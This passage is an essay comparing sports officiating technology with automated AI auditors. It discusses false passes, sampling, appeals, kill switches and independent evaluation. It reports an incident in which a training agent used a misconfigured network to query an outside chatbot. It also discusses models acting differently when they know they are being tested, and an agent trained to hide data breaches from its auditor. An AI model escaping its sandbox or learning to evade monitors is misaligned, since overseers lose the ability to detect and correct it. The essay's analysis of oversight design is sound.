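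Sport also has thousands of spectators, many of whom want the ruling to be wrong. When somebody switched off part of Wimbledon's tracking, the players and the umpire discovered the fault within one game. OpenAI published its findings about the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, although developers had been using it throughout. The comparison is a little unfair, since a missing call is much easier to notice than a badly written test. But it suggests that openness works best when outsiders have a reason to look for mistakes and can recognise them.

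### What a missed fault can cost

A wrong call in sport usually loses a player or team a point or a run, and rarely a place in the division. A fault that an AI overseer misses could be trivial, or it could let an agent leak private data or damage software that many people use.

An average success rate is much less informative when errors vary widely in importance. In baseball, the strike that Starling Marte failed to challenge was worth about 24 times as many runs as the call that Nathaniel Lowe got reversed. For AI systems, the gap between a badly named variable and deliberate sabotage is far wider and hard to express in common units. A monitor that catches 99% of faults could still be a bad one if it misses most of the sabotage.

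Wang and colleagues argue that systems used where the stakes are higher than in baseball need at least as much evaluation. Their concern is school software, which companies often introduce much faster than the seven years baseball took. Developers of advanced AI also work faster than that. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

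Baseball could wait to automate because umpires were already doing the job reasonably well. AI developers can't count on people to check everything, so a long delay in introducing overseers could mean less oversight in the meantime. They could still introduce overseers in stages, as baseball did, by trying one where mistakes do little harm before relying on it where mistakes would be more serious.

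An overseer's good record on minor tasks, however, is weaker evidence than a pitch tracker's good record in the minor leagues, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested or that little is at stake. A curveball drops the same way in a minor-league park as in the World Series, so the minor leagues were a fair test of the tracker.

The people harmed by errors are different too. Athletes choose to compete and accept some bad calls as part of the game, but someone whose hospital loses its records because of a faulty AI agent may never have agreed to any such risk. This strengthens the case for giving outsiders a say in how AI overseers work, though deciding whose votes should count has already proved hard in football, even with a known list of clubs.

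### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Those who held this view argued by analogy that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

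Amodei said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Rivals objected to the idea of a transfer of power. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, had been arguing against what he called a "silent consensus" that AI would take over running society. He said people held this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agreed it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball made the argument in a lecture, which he published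 as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that the views were his own.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposed giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and accused rivals of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

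Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment". All these companies sell AI, so each had a commercial reason to appear more responsible than its competitors.

The argument from self-driving cars applies the accuracy view to driving. Baseball players' dislike of full automation suggests that people may reasonably want something besides fewer mistakes. But players who prefer umpires are mostly accepting extra mistakes for themselves, while people who insist on driving also put pedestrians at risk. The case for using the more accurate machine is therefore stronger in driving than in baseball.

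Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task also has a parallel in baseball, where the league defines the strike zone and the machine applies it. An AI overseer that decides whether an answer is safe enough is completing a task, but it may also be settling what "safe enough" means, because nobody has written the standard down in full.

His rivals' promise of human control is no clearer. Premier League referees have the final say, yet they nearly always change their decision when a video assistant sends them to the screen. People may also give up control willingly. Baseball executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation to having players scrutinise their every call. A safety team that releases every model its automated auditor clears also has the final say, but it has little real control unless someone on the team can tell when the auditor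 is wrong.

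## What an AI auditor would need in order to be accepted and to deserve it

A safety team will hear about some of its auditor's mistakes much sooner than others. Suppose, for example, that a company's AI agent has produced 10,000 records of its work, and 100 of them contain a breach, such as sending customers' data to an outside address. An automated auditor reads every record, detects 90% of the breaches, and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless records.

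| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No breach | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The auditor is right about 97.9% of the records, yet more than two-thirds of its flags are false.

### Nobody contests a false pass

The developer has a good reason to appeal the false flags. If a person reviews each one and always decides correctly, all 198 disappear and the auditor's accuracy rises to 99.9%. But the ten missed breaches remain, because the developer gains nothing by pointing them out and probably doesn't know about them.

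In baseball, a batter can challenge a wrong strike call and a catcher can challenge a wrong ball call, so someone on the field has a reason to contest either mistake. When an AI auditor misses a breach, the people harmed are usually not there to contest it. Customers may not learn for months that an agent leaked their data, and may never learn that an auditor passed it.

If only the developer can appeal, appeals can even make the auditor worse at catching breaches. The developer might appeal against all 288 flags, since it has little to lose. If reviewers wrongly clear one in ten of the true flags, the number of missed breaches rises from 10 to 19. The developer's appeals would not correct any of the 10 original misses.

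Somebody therefore has to check passes without waiting for a complaint. People can't read all 9,712, so they should choose some at random, which also stops the developer from predicting which ones they will read. If k breaches are hidden among N passes and people check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The table assumes that a reviewer always recognises a breach and takes ten minutes over each record.

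| Passes checked | Hours of work | Missed breaches found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 500 | 83 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 1.0 | 66% |
| 2,500 | 417 | 2.6 | 95% |

Random checks are a slow way to catch breaches. They are more useful for estimating how many the auditor misses, though even that takes a lot of reading. If people checked 1,000 passes and found no breaches, they still couldn't be confident that the auditor had missed only a few. If it had missed 27 among all the passes, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none. An auditor that caught 90 breaches and missed 27 would have a detection rate of 77%.

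Planting known breaches is an easier way to measure an auditor's detection rate than random checks, but it only covers the kinds of breach that somebody thought to plant. Random checks can find other kinds, so an auditor needs both. A company could also pay outsiders for every false pass they find, which would give someone a reason to challenge the auditor's passes. But the outsiders would have to read the records, some of which contain the customer data that the audit is supposed to protect.

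### A rule with room for doubt

Nobody can call a flag false until the auditor's operator has published what counts as a breach. "Misusing data" is too vague, but a developer can check a flag against a rule such as "sending customer data to an address that the task did not specify", and can criticise the rule if it covers harmless work.

For some risks, nobody can write such a rule yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing evidence before anyone tries to certify that a company is safe. That order seems right for loss of control, but it is no reason to delay a rule about leaked data.

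The auditor should also estimate how likely each record is to contain a breach, and people should decide the cases near the cutoff. Under cricket's umpire's call rule, the umpire's original decision stands in close cases. An audit usually has no earlier human decision to fall back on, so the reviewer has to start from the record.

Reading the passes that the auditor rates most likely to contain a breach could find missed breaches much faster than random checks. If the 500 passes with the highest estimates contain six of the ten missed breaches, reading them would find all six, while reading 500 random passes would find one about half the time. Random checks would still be necessary, because the auditor may confidently pass a breach if it shares the agent's blind spot. Somebody also has to test the estimates by checking that about 30% of the records given a 30% chance of a breach turn out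 to contain one.

Anthropic handled a close case badly in its August 2026 risk report, because readers of the public version had little way of knowing how close it was. In that version, the company said AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

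### Appeals and the power to stop

Appeals against an auditor's flags should go to someone who works for neither the developer nor the auditor's maker. That person needs evidence from a source other than the auditor, such as the computer's own log of where the agent sent files. A second AI judge would be a poor substitute for this person because it may repeat the auditor's mistake.

Baseball's limit on challenges would suit an audit well. A team keeps its challenge when it wins, so a developer that appealed only false flags could clear all 198, while one that appealed every flag would soon lose the right to appeal. But two honest mistakes would also end a developer's appeals and leave every remaining false flag in place, so a fee for each failed appeal might be fairer.

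Someone also needs the right to appeal against a pass. OpenAI offers a partial version of this right, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report on the company's safety arrangements. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and its internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Employees may well see failures that outsiders never would, but they have to ask a group inside the company to publish something embarrassing, and customers have no equivalent right.

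The operator must also name who can stop the agent after an alarm, and who can stop the auditor itself. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give the order may take longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If they spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time, and they would have needed someone on duty who could give the order alone.

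The power to stop the auditor is riskier, because a developer could use it to escape an inconvenient audit. Wimbledon took the off switch away from its operators after their mistake in 2025, but an auditor that starts flagging everything needs one. A good compromise would be to let a few named people switch the auditor off, on condition that the agent it audits stops too. OpenAI has a similar rule for the central system that issues its halt orders. If that system fails, research models stop producing output, so nobody can mistake a broken control for permission to continue.

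### Failures and trials

The auditor's operator should log every verdict, appeal and reversal, along with any period when the auditor was not running. It should publish the totals, including how many passing verdicts people checked, because a low number of reported misses means little if nobody looked for them.

日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even if they caused no harm, and discloses them when possible and appropriate. The word "appropriate" leaves the company a lot of discretion. However, OpenAI has let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks examining the system that monitors its own AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version that was running until 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic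 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An auditor's users need to know both what went wrong and whether the repair worked.

Before an auditor's verdicts have consequences, its operator could run it alongside human reviewers for a few months, as baseball tested its automated strike zone in the minor leagues. Developers would learn what the auditor's rule catches, and the people reviewing its flags whether they can keep up.

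AI companies have already taken part in trials of outside review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. False flags would hurt these companies. A trial should also include those whom a missed breach would hurt, such as a hospital that lets an agent handle its records, because they may want the auditor to flag much more than the companies would.

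### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that outside review has advanced considerably, but that the company under review still controls much of the process. People carried out the assessment, but anyone running an automated auditor from outside the company would need similar access and freedom to publish.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This is a good way to report uncertainty because it shows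 readers how weak the central estimate is.

Anthropic could redact any evidence that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

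Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that they made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research could be commercially valuable and dangerous. But it also gives the company a lot of room to remove evidence only because it is awkward, and readers can't tell whether that has happened.

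Cotra had explained in September that publishing evidence matters because it lets other scientists tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. METR's readers in November had to trust its judgement instead.

Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But a company that can withdraw a question halfway through has some control over the findings, even if it never changes the conclusions.

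### Who owns and pays the overseer

A developer that owns its auditor can quietly adjust it. In the invented case, the developer could raise the level of suspicion needed for a flag. This would reduce the 198 false flags and save the developer many hours of appeals, but it would also let through more breaches that harm other people.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial condition. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses money from AI companies and donations from staff at the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from advising the European Union's AI Office. However, it accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

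SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. Gyges pointed out that free use of a model is worth a lot of money, that METR employed only about 35 people, and that some of them had close friends at AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can throw METR out.

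METR's record of challenging Anthropic weakens the charge that it is too close to the company to criticise it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and the evaluators challenged the company again in November. They also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and they had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Gyges's point about access is harder to answer, because METR itself acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with that worry may hold back without anyone asking it to.

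One solution is for developers to pay into a common fund and for a separate body to choose each auditor and set how readily it raises flags. A developer could then not dismiss an auditor for being strict. The body would need members who represent people outside the industry, or the developers might come to control it too. OpenAI has backed two Californian bills, one on a system for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. An industry can support standards in the hope of keeping them mild, so the wording of the bills will matter more than OpenAI's endorsement.

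### Internal review and the law

For now, companies make most decisions about their advanced models internally. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and industries such as aviation rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documents before certain major training runs continue, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

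In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release, but by then employees may already have been using a model with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

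The EU's AI Act requires that people can understand, override and stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027. An auditor that reads a coding agent's records would usually not count as high-risk.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Under the Act, two groups could also challenge a false pass. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a serious risk. Both would often have to act without seeing the developer's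 internal records.

A voluntary code of practice accompanies these duties. Developers who sign it agree to have independent experts evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

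OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both the Act and California's law on advanced AI. The framework's process for assessing serious risks covers released models, but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

### Whether openness teaches developers how to pass

Appeals and disclosure slow audits down. In the invented case, one reviewer would need 48 hours to hear appeals against all 288 flags, at ten minutes per appeal. That is tolerable for an audit of finished work, but a monitor watching a live agent has to act within seconds. It could block the action first and allow an appeal afterwards, so that a false alarm would only delay the developer.

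Openness may also help developers learn how to pass the audit. Every successful appeal reveals a little about what the auditor will let pass. Suppose the developer trains its agent on these decisions, and the agent commits as many breaches as before but hides them better, so the auditor detects only 60%. True flags fall from 90 to 60, and the developer can announce that confirmed breaches are down by a third, even though the auditor now misses 40 breaches instead of 10. People checking 1,000 random passes would find about four missed breaches on average, compared with one before, which should at least make them suspicious.

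This is a good reason to keep some things secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the rule itself. A developer that learns from the rule not to send customer data to outside addresses has learned what the auditor was meant to teach. The auditor's exact instructions, its test scenarios and the choice of which passes to check can stay secret, because knowing them mainly helps an agent avoid detection. METR drew a similar line in its report on how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. Cotra notes that METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

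The operator could also run a second auditor whose verdicts the developer never sees, and compare the two sets of results. If the first auditor's flags fell sharply but the second's didn't, that would suggest the agent had learned to fool the first. Since the developer can't appeal against verdicts it never sees, the operator should use them only to measure the first auditor, not to penalise anyone.
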